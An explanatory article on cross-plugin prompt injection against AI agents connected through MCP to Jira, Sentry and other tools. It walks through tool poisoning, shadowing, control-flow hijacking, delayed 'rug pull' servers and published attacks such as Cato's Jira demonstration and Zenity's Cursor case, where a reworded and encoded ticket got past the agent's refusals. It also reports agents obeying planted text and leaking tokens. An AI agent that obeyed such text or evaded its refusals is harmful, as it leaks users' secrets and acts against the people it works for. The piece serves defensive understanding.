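# Cross-plugin injection through Jira integrations, and false tickets that ask staff for credentials

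## How AI agents are connected to Jira and other tools

Cross-plugin injection is an attack on AI agents that use several outside tools. "Plugin" is an older word for such a tool. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools to search, read and change a company's records. Text returned by one tool may contain an attacker's instructions, and the model may follow them using a different tool that the attacker could not have reached directly.

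Jira, Atlassian's work-tracking software, is exposed to cross-plugin injection because strangers can often write into it and employees act on what they read there. An attack can result in a false ticket, filed from a colleague's account, that reports a nonexistent problem and presses support staff to enter their passwords where the attacker can collect them.

### Who writes tickets and who acts on them

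A Jira ticket is the record of one piece of work, with a title, a description, a status, a person responsible and a thread of comments. Atlassian long called it an "issue" and is now renaming it a "work item". Software teams use Jira for bugs and planned features. Jira Service Management is a related help-desk product, where people outside the team send requests and support staff answer them.

Atlassian's *What are space roles in Jira Service Management?* calls the people who send requests "customers". They can send requests through a web portal, by email or through a widget on a page. Customers can also be employees. Atlassian's *Explore roles for a service project* gives the examples of a new hire who needs help setting up a computer and a software buyer who has run into an error. Customers need no licence. Licensed support staff, whom Atlassian calls "agents" (here meaning people, not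 AI agents), work through the queue of requests and see both the comments meant for the customer and the internal ones. Colleagues from other teams, typically developers, can add internal comments, for example to explain the cause of a bug.

Email is the most open of these routes. Atlassian's *What are customer permission settings for email requests?* describes two settings. Under the first, anyone who emails the help desk automatically becomes a customer. Under the second, staff must first create an account for the sender, and Jira ignores requests from everyone else.

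According to Atlassian's *How does Jira Service Management process email requests?*, Jira collects unread mail every minute and discards automatic replies, delivery failures and anything the mail server has marked as spam. This filter relies on headers generated by mail software, so a message from a real person's mailbox passes, whatever it asks for. On free sites created since December 2020, Atlassian also runs DMARC, which checks that the sender is who the message claims. This stops attackers from impersonating someone else's domain, but not from writing from their own address. A message that passes goes straight into the support team's queue, where Jira displays up to 32,767 characters of it, or several thousand words. A site can also let outsiders comment on an existing ticket by quoting its number in an email.

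### The Model Context Protocol, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

The AI application, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, is the host. It runs the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host, and for each server the host keeps a separate connector, the client, which talks to that server and no other. (Atlassian's own pages use "MCP client" loosely, for the whole application.) A piece of work then goes roughly like this:

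1. The host asks each server which tools it has. The server answers with a name for each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The host puts these into the model's context, the body of text the model works from when it produces its next output.
2. The user asks for something. The model reads the request alongside the descriptions, decides whether a tool would help, picks one and writes the arguments for it. Model Context Protocol's specification calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason.
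3. The host sends the call to the server. The example in the announcement of the July 2026 revision, by Model Context Protocol (2026), is a call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters", plus a few fields that identify the application. The server carries the call out using credentials that somebody arranged beforehand, perhaps the user's own sign-in, perhaps a token for a shared account.
4. The server returns a result, most often text, and the host adds it to the context. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool, which may belong to a different server.

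The model sets the order of the calls as it goes, based on what it has read so far. This is most of what makes an agent useful, but it also gives anyone who supplies text at step 1 or step 4 some influence over what happens next.

Even honest servers use tool descriptions to influence the model. The software vendor Speakeasy publishes a copy of Atlassian's tool list, in which the description of one search tool includes an instruction to "ALWAYS use this tool to search for Jira and Confluence content" except in certain cases. This instruction helps the model choose the right tool, but it comes from the server's operator, not the user, and the model has no basis for treating it differently from any other instruction. A hostile operator can use the same field for tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool description) or tool shadowing (changing how the model uses another server's tools).

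The specification has said since at least its November 2024 version that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call (Model Context Protocol, 2024). In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the same passage leaves the design of the interface to whoever builds the host. A host therefore does not break the protocol by running some calls without asking.

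### One context for every server's text

The Model Context Protocol architecture page states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps this principle in the July 2026 revision. This separation is real between the programs. A documentation server has no connection to the Jira server and does not hold anyone's Jira password.

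The separation ends at the host, whose listed duties include "context aggregation across clients". The host combines text from the documentation server and Jira in one context, and the model that reads it can call the tools of both. An attacker who controls the documentation server can therefore reach Jira without direct access to it, as long as the model reads the attacker's text and has permission to write tickets.

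Developers can push a model to treat tool results as information and take orders only from the user, but nothing in the protocol enforces this. The specification obliges servers to sanitise their outputs and recommends that hosts validate results before the model gets them. It also lets a server label a result with its intended audience, its priority and the time it was last changed, but none of these labels marks a passage as data that carries no authority. The programmer Simon Willison gave the underlying reason in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). Language models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their origin, he wrote, because everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" before the model processes it. Warnings in the developer's prompt make the model less likely to obey a stranger, but Willison argues that nobody can say how far to trust them, because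 there are so many ways to phrase a malicious instruction.

Willison had earlier named this problem prompt injection. It happens when a model reads material containing instructions and follows them as if its user had written them. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave, because here the user is usually the victim and often has no idea that anything has happened.

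What turns a misled model into a security problem is the authority it holds. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a program with legitimate authority that somebody without that authority tricks into using it. The familiar case is a web browser: a hostile page makes the browser send a command to the visitor's home router, and the router accepts it because it comes from inside the house. An agent with a Jira connection is in the browser's position. When it files a ticket on an attacker's behalf, Jira checks the account, finds a genuine employee with permission to create tickets, and creates the ticket. The check worked correctly and was of no use. (Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" mainly for something narrower, a flaw in which an intermediary server lets an attacker reuse the consent a user gave earlier. The broader meaning is the one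 that matters for cross-plugin injection.)

Cross-plugin injection predates MCP. In 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT accepted plugins, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that a web page read through one plugin could trigger another. In the first instance, a page caused ChatGPT to search for flights through Expedia's travel plugin without the user asking. Rehberger suggested the name "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" in *ChatGPT Plugins*, by analogy with cross-site request forgery in browsers, and then looked for a plugin that could do more.

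*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that uses two ChatGPT plugins to steal email. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Instructions on the page lead ChatGPT to fetch the victim's latest email through Zapier, a plugin the victim has allowed to access their mail. ChatGPT summarises the email, appends the summary to a web address belonging to the attacker, and opens that address with WebPilot, which sends the summary to the attacker. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of an injection that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins.

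Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in. Rehberger noted that without the login, an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to click the confirmation link too. He also recommended that plugins be unable to invoke one another by default. MCP hosts instead allow tools to be combined, because that is what people want them for.

Rehberger's chain has all three parts of what Willison later named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can make an agent with all three send out its user's data. Willison criticizes MCP in particular for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. Each vendor may have secured its own product, but the user can still combine those products into an agent with all three, and no vendor can see the combination.

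### Atlassian's server and Atlassian's warning

Atlassian released its own MCP server in May 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026. It runs in Atlassian's cloud and covers Jira, Jira Service Management, the Confluence wiki, the code host Bitbucket and several other products. A second version is now out, and existing connections to the first will switch to the new tools automatically on 1 March 2027.

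Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated in November 2026, lists dozens of tools for Jira alone. To save space in the context, the server initially lists only a small primary set and lets the model look up the rest when it needs them. The primary set includes tools for reading a ticket and its comments, searching all tickets, and creating, editing and commenting on tickets. Tools that delete tickets or administer Jira are off until an administrator enables them, but the list gives no such restriction for the tools that write. According to Atlassian figures reported by TechInformed, nearly a third of the operations that customers' agents perform through MCP create or change something.

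The user normally connects the agent by signing in through OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets one application act for a user in another without being given their password. The agent then has that user's permissions, and the server ["never grants access beyond what the user already has"](Atlassian).

An exception to that limit is data from connected outside services such as GitLab and Jenkins. For this data, the server checks the user's Jira permissions, not the permissions set in the service itself, according to Atlassian's *Supported tools* page for administrators. Unattended programs can connect with an API token, a long-lived key, if an administrator allows it.

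Administrators can also restrict which AI applications may connect, from which network addresses and by which sign-in method. Atlassian applies these checks to every call, but the agent in a cross-plugin attack passes them because it is an approved application on an approved network. Some companies do not use Atlassian's server. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports more than four million downloads of mcp-atlassian, an unofficial open-source alternative.

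In its notice to customers, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and names four risks: prompt injection, malicious instructions from a server, a server that becomes malicious after the customer has come to trust it, and tools with deceptively similar names. Atlassian advises customers to give the agent as little access as possible, have a person approve any action that changes data, vet every tool source and pin it to a known version, and log what the agent does. It adds that these measures are not exhaustive. The advice is sound, but it leaves most of the work to the customer. This is partly fair, since Atlassian runs its own server but does not control what else a customer connects to the same host.

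In his note *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025), Willison wrote that Atlassian's server has all three parts of the trifecta on its own: it can read private data, it takes in tickets from the public, and it can post replies the public will see. He doubted that Atlassian could do much from its side, and suggested blocking replies that an attacker could read unless a person confirms them.

### A company with three connections

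A hypothetical software company gives its support engineers a desktop assistant with three MCP servers. The first belongs to an outside firm and searches the manuals of a programming library the company uses. The second is Atlassian's. The third is a small in-house server that looks up records in the customer database.

| Server | What its tools do | Whose rights they use | Whose words can appear in the results |
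|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation (outside firm) | Search and fetch manual pages | None inside the company | The firm, or anyone who takes over its server |
| Jira (Atlassian) | Read, search, create, edit and comment on tickets | The support engineer who signed in | Staff, customers, and anyone who emails the help desk |
| Customer database (in-house) | Run read-only queries | A shared service account that can read every customer's record | Customers, in fields they fill in themselves |

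In routine use, an engineer asks the agent why a customer's exports keep failing. The agent reads the customer's ticket, looks up the account in the database, checks the manual and files a bug ticket for the developers. The new ticket comes from the engineer's account, so the developers and any other support staff who read it have good reason to believe a colleague wrote it. If the agent also comments on the original ticket, the customer may be able to read that comment.

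The private data here is in the database and in internal tickets, and untrusted text can arrive through all three servers. Data can leave through comments the customer can see and, less obviously, through the search terms the agent sends to the documentation server, which go to an outside company. To steal customer records, an attacker needs the agent to read hostile text, retrieve the records and send them out by one of these routes. For a false ticket, the agent only has to read one hostile passage and create one ticket. It doesn't need to access the database, because the attacker wants the password of whoever opens the ticket.

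## How one MCP server can misuse another server's tools

In the company with three connections, the documentation server cannot reach Jira, but the text in its tool list and answers can be enough to make the model misuse another server's tool.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes attackers who publish a useful server, compromise someone else's, or alter a server after people have adopted it. Users get little help spotting these servers. To list a server in the MCP registry, a developer only has to prove control of a GitHub repository or a web domain, and nobody reviews the code. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but Python's public package index offered two unofficial ones with names that looked official.

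A server that users install on their own computer runs as an ordinary program with their permissions, so it can read files and saved passwords directly, without the model. A remote server, like the documentation server, can act only through the model.

### Instructions in a tool description

An attacker can add a sentence about one tool to another tool's description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives the example of a weather server whose description tells the model to add a hidden recipient whenever it sends an email. Later, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report. The model correctly picks the trusted email tool and fills in the address the user gave, but also puts the attacker's address in the blind-copy field. The email server receives a valid request from an authorised user and sends both copies.

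The weather server's operator could not have called the email tool, but the model called it with the user's rights. This can happen even if the user never asks about the weather, because the model reads the weather tool's description either way. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack with two harmless tools, and it succeeded in eight of ten attempts with a weather tool and seven of ten with a tool that fetches web pages. The sample is small, but it shows that the attack's success is not a rare accident.

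Many hosts do not display tool descriptions by default, so a person who approves a server may never see the text that the model reads. The model also reads the many other fields in a tool's schema, such as the titles and default values of its arguments, so checking the description alone would not be enough. Shen and colleagues report that researchers at the security company CyberArk got a model to follow instructions placed in a made-up field that the researchers had added to the schema.

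Whether a model follows the instructions in a poisoned description depends partly on the host. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a server with such a description and ran it fifteen times on each of ten combinations of host and model. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the instructions every time in fast-agent, an open-source host, and never in the code editor Cursor. The difference was mostly due to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 100% to 6.7% (one run in fifteen). The prompt did not protect every model, since Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 still followed the poisoned instructions every time in Cursor itself.

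### Poisoning, shadowing and look-alikes

Guo and colleagues credit the security company Invariant Labs with disclosing tool poisoning in April 2025 and with first describing shadowing. People often use the two words for the same attack because the weather example is both. *MCP-38*, a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives them separate entries. Poisoning refers to where the attacker hides the instruction (in the tool's own description), and shadowing refers to which tool the instruction affects (one from another server).

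Tool poisoning and tool shadowing can each happen without the other. A weather tool whose description tells the model to ignore all competing weather tools is poisoned, but it doesn't shadow them, because the attacker wants the model to call this tool and give it the user's location. A server with harmless descriptions can still shadow another server's tool by putting an instruction in a result, where it stays in the context and changes how the model later uses that tool. A host can catch poisoning by inspecting descriptions, but to catch shadowing it has to examine the call to the trusted tool and check where the arguments came from.

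Shen and colleagues also use "tool shadowing" in another sense, for a tool whose name is close to that of a trusted one. The model calls this tool instead of the trusted one. Their summary table also describes shadowing between servers as a clash of names, although the full entry describes planted instructions.

Other researchers classify the same attacks differently. Zhao and colleagues sort them into twelve categories by the part of the server that carries them, and Guo and colleagues list 31 by method. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the part of the system that should stop them, such as the host, the server or the registry. That part is hard to identify for shadowing, because the trusted server receives a valid request and only the host has access to both the request and the text that prompted it.

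### Instructions in a tool result

A hostile server can also put the instruction in the response it returns when the agent calls it. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to book a flight. The booking tool reserves the ticket, then returns a confirmation that includes an instruction to book a particular hotel with a separate tool. The agent books the hotel, although the user never mentioned one.

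Legitimate tools often return results that call for another step, such as an error message that names a missing field, and people expect an agent to take that step without asking. An instruction in a tool's result looks much like these, so a model has some reason to act on it.

Errico and colleagues built a working server around this weakness. It offers two tools, one that returns documentation for a programming library and one that accepts feedback. The documentation tool is genuine and useful. The attack is in the reply to the feedback tool, and it runs as follows:

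1. The agent sends some feedback. The server's reply thanks it and gives a reference number and a time, as a real feedback form would.
2. The same reply then states that the request is incomplete. It presents the missing information as something the user's own IT department requires, and lists what it wants: the contents of configuration files that commonly hold passwords, the details of every database connection, and security settings.
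3. The reply tells the agent to collect all this with whatever other tools it has, and to send it back through the feedback tool.
4. The agent reads the files and queries the other servers, using the user's rights, and passes what it finds to the feedback tool as an ordinary argument.

The attacker's server never accesses a file or database itself. It doesn't need a list of the agent's other tools, because the model identifies them. The data comes back through the feedback tool, so the server can reply with another request and repeat the process. The tool's description also calls for detailed feedback, including logs and outputs from all the user's other servers, so the server combines a poisoned description with a poisoned result.

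Errico and colleagues report that several commercial AI agents complied. They do not name the agents or say how often each one did, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but little about how likely it is to work. Zhao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for attacks through results on every host and model they tried, but they count an attack as successful when the model passes hostile content on to the user. Getting a model to call a second tool is a further step, which their figure does not measure.

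An attacker can target individual customers more easily through a tool's results than through its description. Everyone who looks at the tool list, including a security team, sees the same description, but the operator of a remote server can generate each result separately and add the hostile passage for one customer on one afternoon.

### Tools that pose as a necessary step

A server can get between an agent and a trusted tool without giving the model any suspicious instructions. An agent decides its control flow, the order in which it calls tools, largely from the descriptions of what each tool needs and provides. An attacker can therefore write a description that makes a hostile tool look like the natural step before or after a popular one. Li, Liao and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking in *Les Dissonances* (April 2025).

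Their main example uses a real YouTube search tool that takes its input in an odd format, a comma-separated list with the search words first and the maximum number of videos second. The researchers wrote a second tool and truthfully described it as a helper that puts a query into this format. When a user asked for videos, the agent called the helper first and then passed its output to the YouTube tool.

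The helper did the formatting, but it also sent the user's query to a server that the researchers controlled, which could change the search words before returning them. In their demonstration, a search that mentioned a certain presidential candidate came back as a search for scandals about that candidate. The YouTube tool then ran the altered search correctly, and the user received real videos for a search they had not made. The helper had no access to YouTube and didn't need it, because the agent passed the helper's output to the YouTube tool.

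Many ordinary tools can be exploited in a similar way. One news tool requires a company's stock symbol instead of its name, so the researchers offered a tool that converts names to symbols. The agent used it even though GPT-4o already knew the symbols. Agents also called tools for explaining error messages, checking that data was valid JSON, and screening the user's request for prompt injection. The screening tool let the attacker read the request before any other tool ran. Agents called another tool, which offered to check database queries for security faults, before running each query. Zhao and colleagues describe a more direct version, a "security check" whose description requires the agent to run it after every other tool and give it their output.

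Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm a hostile tool can do once it is in the sequence. One is polluting, which means falsifying what the user gets. The hostile tool can change the trusted tool's input by running before it, as in the YouTube case, or change its output by running after it. They built one that claimed to validate financial data but raised every stock price by 10%.

The other is harvesting, or collecting data that other tools produced. In the two frameworks they studied, a tool cannot read another tool's results, but it can declare an argument and describe what belongs there, and the model will fill it in from the context. Their example is a tool that checks whether a place name is written correctly. The description of its argument also asks for the user's current location, and the agent supplied the location if it knew it.

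To see how common the vulnerabilities were, the researchers built Chord, a scanner that attacks tools automatically. For each target, a language model reads the tool's description and writes a malicious companion tool. Chord then gives a test agent five different tasks that call for the target tool, and records whether the agent also calls the companion. If fewer than three attempts succeed, Chord rewrites the companion's description in terms that models tend to favour and tries again. If the hijack works, Chord then tests harvesting and polluting, with five attempts each.

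The researchers collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used kits for building agents, and got 66 running. They left out tools that needed a paid account or complex setup.

| | LangChain (37 tools) | Llama-Index (29 tools) | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 27 | 23 | 50 (75%) |
| Data harvested | 27 | 21 | 48 (72%) |
| Results falsified | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

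The introduction to *Les Dissonances* gives the 72% and 68% as shares of the tools that Chord could hijack, but in the paper's table they are shares of all 66 tools. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, they would be 96% and 90%. So the hard part is getting into the sequence of tool calls, since stealing or falsifying data after that nearly always worked at least once.

Throughout, a tool counts as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This low threshold exaggerates the success of hijacking less than it might seem to. Among the hijacked tools, the typical success rate was 100% when the companion ran before the target, and 60% to 80% when it ran after. Falsifying results was less reliable, succeeding in two or more of the five attempts for half of the affected tools.

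The YouTube tool is "vulnerable" in the sense that its input needs preparing and the agent will let any tool on its list help prepare it. The weakness is in the agent, and the YouTube tool has no bug that its developer could fix.

Chord ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and on LangChain and Llama-Index tools, not MCP servers. Li and colleagues argue that MCP is open to the same attack because its hosts also choose tools by their descriptions. They also argue that models with stronger reasoning are usually easier to hijack because they better understand how the two tools fit together. The first argument is convincing on design grounds. The second is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem, though the 75% figure was measured on an older model.

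Some defences against prompt injection target commands in tool results, but the companion's results contain no commands, only a wrong search phrase or stock price. Li and colleagues tried four existing defences on ten of the hijacked tools. One, spotlighting, puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Another uses a trained classifier to look for injected commands. When the companion ran before the target, hijacking succeeded in about 78% of attempts with no defence, 60% with spotlighting and 77% with the classifier. Filtering out tools that the task did not need worked somewhat better, but sometimes removed the legitimate tool as well.

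The documentation server's operator could use the same trick by adding a tool that turns rough notes into a well-structured bug report and describing it as a step to take before filing one. When an engineer asks for a ticket, the agent would send the draft to the outside firm for formatting and get back an altered version. The agent would then file that version through Atlassian's server, as the engineer asked.

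### Servers that turn hostile later

All of these attacks are harder to catch if the server is harmless at first. In a rug pull, the operator offers a good service, waits until users have inspected and approved it, and then changes the tool descriptions, the results or the program itself.

A delayed attack has happened at least once outside the laboratory. In September 2025 somebody altered an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark so that it silently copied every outgoing message to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week and had already gone through fifteen clean versions. This was not a cross-server attack, because the Postmark server already handled the emails and could copy them without misleading the model.

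A server with no such access can use the delay to get past the people and programs that guard the model. *MCP-38* describes a calculator tool that passes its review and, six months later, gets a new description containing an instruction to steal cloud credentials. The user has already approved the calculator, and Shen and colleagues write that current MCP applications do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. In 2025 security researchers found a related flaw in Cursor, known as MCPoison. Cursor continued to treat a tool set-up as approved after someone had changed what it ran. Pinning a server to a known version helps with software that the user installs, but the operator of a remote server can change its replies without the user installing anything.

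In August 2026, *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues) tested delayed attacks, in which a hostile server returns unaltered results for a set number of calls and then starts to alter them. The server's tool descriptions never change, so a scanner that reads them would find nothing at any stage. The researchers wrote 360 tasks in four areas, including financial analysis and code repository management, and ran them on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. On average, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received an altered result.

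That average covers nine types of attack with very different success rates. In one, the server stops supplying data, which counts as a success almost every time because the agent has nowhere else to get the answer. Giving the agent genuine data about the wrong company or repository worked about 91% of the time. Attempts to get secrets out of the agent succeeded much less often. When the server asked outright for something like a password file, between 5% and 11% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. When it gathered the material in small pieces over many calls, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-5 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to developers training models to be wary of commands in tool results, but not of facts.

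They also conclude that the honest phase lowers the agent's resistance, because a model would more easily refuse the same manipulation on a first call. Their results do not establish this. They report no comparison with a server that is hostile from the start, so the 69.5% doesn't show how much the waiting contributed. The case that delay helps a server get past human reviewers and scanners is much stronger than the case that it makes the model easier to manipulate.

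Waiting also helps the defender, because the server's answers during the honest phase provide a record of its normal behavior. The researchers built a monitor, SHIELD, that compares later answers with that record and blocks those that differ too much. SHIELD reduced the attacks' average success rate to 42.7%, but it did little to stop attacks that returned data on the wrong company or repository, because such data looks normal.

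The tests used one server at a time, and the tasks mostly involved looking things up. None had the agent create or change a record in a way that was hard to undo, so the tests don't measure how often an attack that ends in a Jira ticket would succeed. But if an agent accepts false data far more readily than it follows strange instructions, as the tests suggest, an attacker who wants a ticket filed may do best to supply false data instead of instructions.

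### From a manual page to a Jira ticket

Suppose an attacker takes over the documentation server after the company has used it for months. If the agent's routine ends with filing a bug ticket for the developers, the attacker only has to put false information in the manual. When a page describes a serious fault that does not exist, the agent has a false finding that it has already been asked to report.

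A question that does not call for a ticket asks more of the attacker, because the text must also bring about the call. None of the studies above ran this exact chain. Errico and colleagues come closest, with a documentation server whose reply sets the agent's other tools to work, although in their experiment those tools gathered information and did not write tickets. With Jira as the target, it would go like this:

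1. The engineer asks how to use a certain export function. The agent calls the documentation server's search tool.
2. The server returns the correct manual page. Below the instructions is a notice about a fault in the installed version, which says that affected teams need to record it in their issue tracker and gives the details to include.
3. The host adds the whole page to the context, where the descriptions of Atlassian's tools already are. The notice does not have to mention Jira, because the model can see that Jira is the issue tracker it has.
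4. The model treats the notice as part of the job. It chooses the tool for creating a ticket and writes the arguments: a project, a title and a description, the last two drawn from the attacker's page.
5. If the host has auto-run switched on, it sends the call at once. Otherwise it shows the engineer a request to file a bug about the function they were just asking about, and the engineer approves it.
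6. The call goes out over the host's connection to Atlassian, under the engineer's sign-in. Atlassian's server finds an approved application and a user with permission to create tickets, and Jira creates the ticket.

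## How a ticket written by an outsider becomes instructions to the agent

An attacker can plant text in the agent's context without running or taking over a server. In the company with three connections, a stranger only has to email the help desk. Jira stores the email as a ticket, Atlassian's server returns the ticket accurately when the agent requests it, and the host adds it to the context like any other tool result.

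Most precautions against hostile servers do not help against this attack. A company can vet Atlassian's server, scan its tool descriptions, find nothing wrong and pin the version, yet still be exposed, because the hostile text is customer data and can arrive in any new ticket.

Information and instructions are also hard to separate in a ticket. An agent should treat a manual page only as information, but a ticket is a request, and an engineer who asks an agent to handle one wants it to do at least some of what the customer asks. A model that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be useless on a help desk, so it has to distinguish the requests a customer is entitled to make from those they are not. For example, a customer might ask the agent to find out why their exports fail, which is part of the job, and in the same polite paragraph ask it to look up another customer's exports, which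 is not.

### A support ticket that collects internal data

In June 2025, weeks after Atlassian released its server, three researchers at the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated the attack on Jira Service Management. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe a sequence that goes like this:

1. The attacker, an outside customer, submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI model.
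2. A support engineer takes the ticket from the queue and asks an AI assistant to deal with it. In the demonstration, the assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and reached Jira through Atlassian's MCP server.
3. The assistant fetches the ticket, and the model follows the attacker's instructions as if they were part of the engineer's request.
4. The model calls Atlassian's tools again, with the engineer's permissions, and reads internal data that the customer could never open.
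5. It writes that data into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker reads it.

The attacker never connects to the MCP server. The attack combines two of the engineer's permissions, reading internal data and replying to customers. The instructions arrive in the ticket and the data leaves through it, so the attacker needs no website to receive the data and no second server to send it.

The last step does depend on where the agent writes. If it posts the data as an internal comment, the attacker gets nothing.

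Waizel and colleagues call the technique "Living Off AI", after "living off the land", a security term for attacks that use programs already installed on the victim's machine. They also point out that the insider in step 2 can be a bot or an automated integration. If a company has an agent summarise every new ticket, the attacker does not have to wait for an engineer. In a second scenario, which they describe but did not demonstrate, the planted text makes the agent add a link to many other issues.

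The researchers' written account omits the number of attempts and whether the assistant asked the engineer to approve each call, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. With an ordinary web search, the researchers also found many companies' support portals that accept tickets from strangers. The search could not show which companies let an agent read those tickets.

Cato proposes a rule that either blocks MCP calls that create, add or edit anything, or raises an alert for them. Cato sells a product that enforces such rules. A block would have stopped step 5, but it would also have stopped the agent from updating tickets for legitimate reasons.

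### From a support email to a developer's files

In Cato's demonstration, the attacker got data out of Jira. In August 2025, researchers at the AI security company Zenity used a Jira ticket to reach files on a developer's computer.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that passes through Zendesk, Jira and the code editor Cursor. The attacker emails a company's support address, and Zendesk, a customer-support system, turns the email into a ticket. Many companies set up Zendesk to copy its tickets into Jira automatically. Cursor's built-in agent can read Jira tickets through an MCP server, so when a developer asks it to help with the ticket, it reads the attacker's text.

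Because Zendesk receives the email, Jira's settings for who may email the help desk do not apply. The ticket also appears alongside tickets from colleagues, which makes it easier for the developer to forget that a stranger wrote it. Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim does not have to open a suspicious link or file. However, the developer still has to ask Cursor about the ticket.

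The researchers tried two targets, with different results.

Developers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in their code repositories. The first test ticket asked for such keys outright. Cursor refused, writing in its displayed reasoning that it should not search for or expose sensitive data. The researchers then reworded the ticket to avoid naming what they wanted. This time Cursor searched the repository, found an access token (a string that a program presents to prove its identity) and sent it out. Auto-run was on, so nobody had to approve any of the steps.

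Zenity Labs describes two ways the agent can leak the token. It can post the token as a comment on the Jira ticket, which is especially useful to the attacker if the company also copies comments back to Zendesk. Or it can open a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains the token, much as in Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins.

Some developers let Cursor read files outside the repository, for example to help with troubleshooting. The researchers put dummy Amazon cloud credentials in the folder where real ones are normally stored. Cursor rejected several tickets that tried to obtain them, again on security grounds. When the researchers reworded and encoded the ticket, Cursor searched the local folders, found the credentials and prepared to send them to an outside website.

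The agent did not send the credentials. The post describes auto-run as enabled when it introduces the test, but later says the researcher had switched it off as a precaution, so the transfer was still waiting for approval. Zenity Labs state that the agent would have sent the credentials automatically with auto-run on. The first test makes this likely, but the second did not show it. The second test did show that Cursor's External-File Protection setting, which was on, does not stop the agent from reading files outside the repository.

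The refusals are evidence that the model's training had some effect. A failed ticket is also risky for the attacker, because a developer who sees Cursor refuse it learns that something is wrong with it, but the attacker can avoid most of that risk by first testing different wordings on their own copy of Cursor. Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, says only that the attack works "at least some of the time", and neither account gives a rate. Willison also reproduces the planted text from the first test, which instructed the agent to report a minor fault that had already been fixed and leave out everything else. A developer who read only the agent's summary would have had no reason to look further.

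Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that it was "a known issue" and that MCP servers, especially those connected to untrusted data, "present a serious risk to users". It advised users to review each server before installing it, to use only servers that access trusted content, and to use a ".cursorignore" file to list sensitive files that the agent should not access.

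Cursor offered the ignore file to protect secrets stored in a repository, as in the first scenario but not the second. Zenity Labs describe the file as a best-effort control. The advice about trusted content is harder to follow. Willison reads it as a recommendation to remove one part of the trifecta, exposure to untrusted text, and doubts this is practical because attackers have so many ways in. A company that took the advice literally would have to disconnect Jira from Cursor or stop copying customers' tickets into Jira.

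### Error reports that imitate advice

The same approach works on records that no person wrote. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page can send a description of the fault to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. The page does this using a key in its code. Sentry deliberately makes this key public, and anyone can use it to submit reports but not to read them.

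Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, describes an attack that starts with that key. Tenet calls it "agentjacking":

1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and uses it to submit a report of an error that never happened.
2. The report contains a command, laid out so that it looks like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve the error.
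3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent takes the command for part of the fix and runs it on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions.

In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that checked what it could access, such as cloud settings and the credentials for private code. A real attacker's package could have stolen them.

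Sentry's MCP server returns error reports and cannot run commands. The harm comes through the command line, a separate tool the developer gave the agent for ordinary programming work.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys accepted invented reports. HEAL Security adds that 71 of them are among the million most popular websites. A stranger can send text to any of the 2,388, but the figure does not count companies that Tenet compromised, since the attack also needs an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands.

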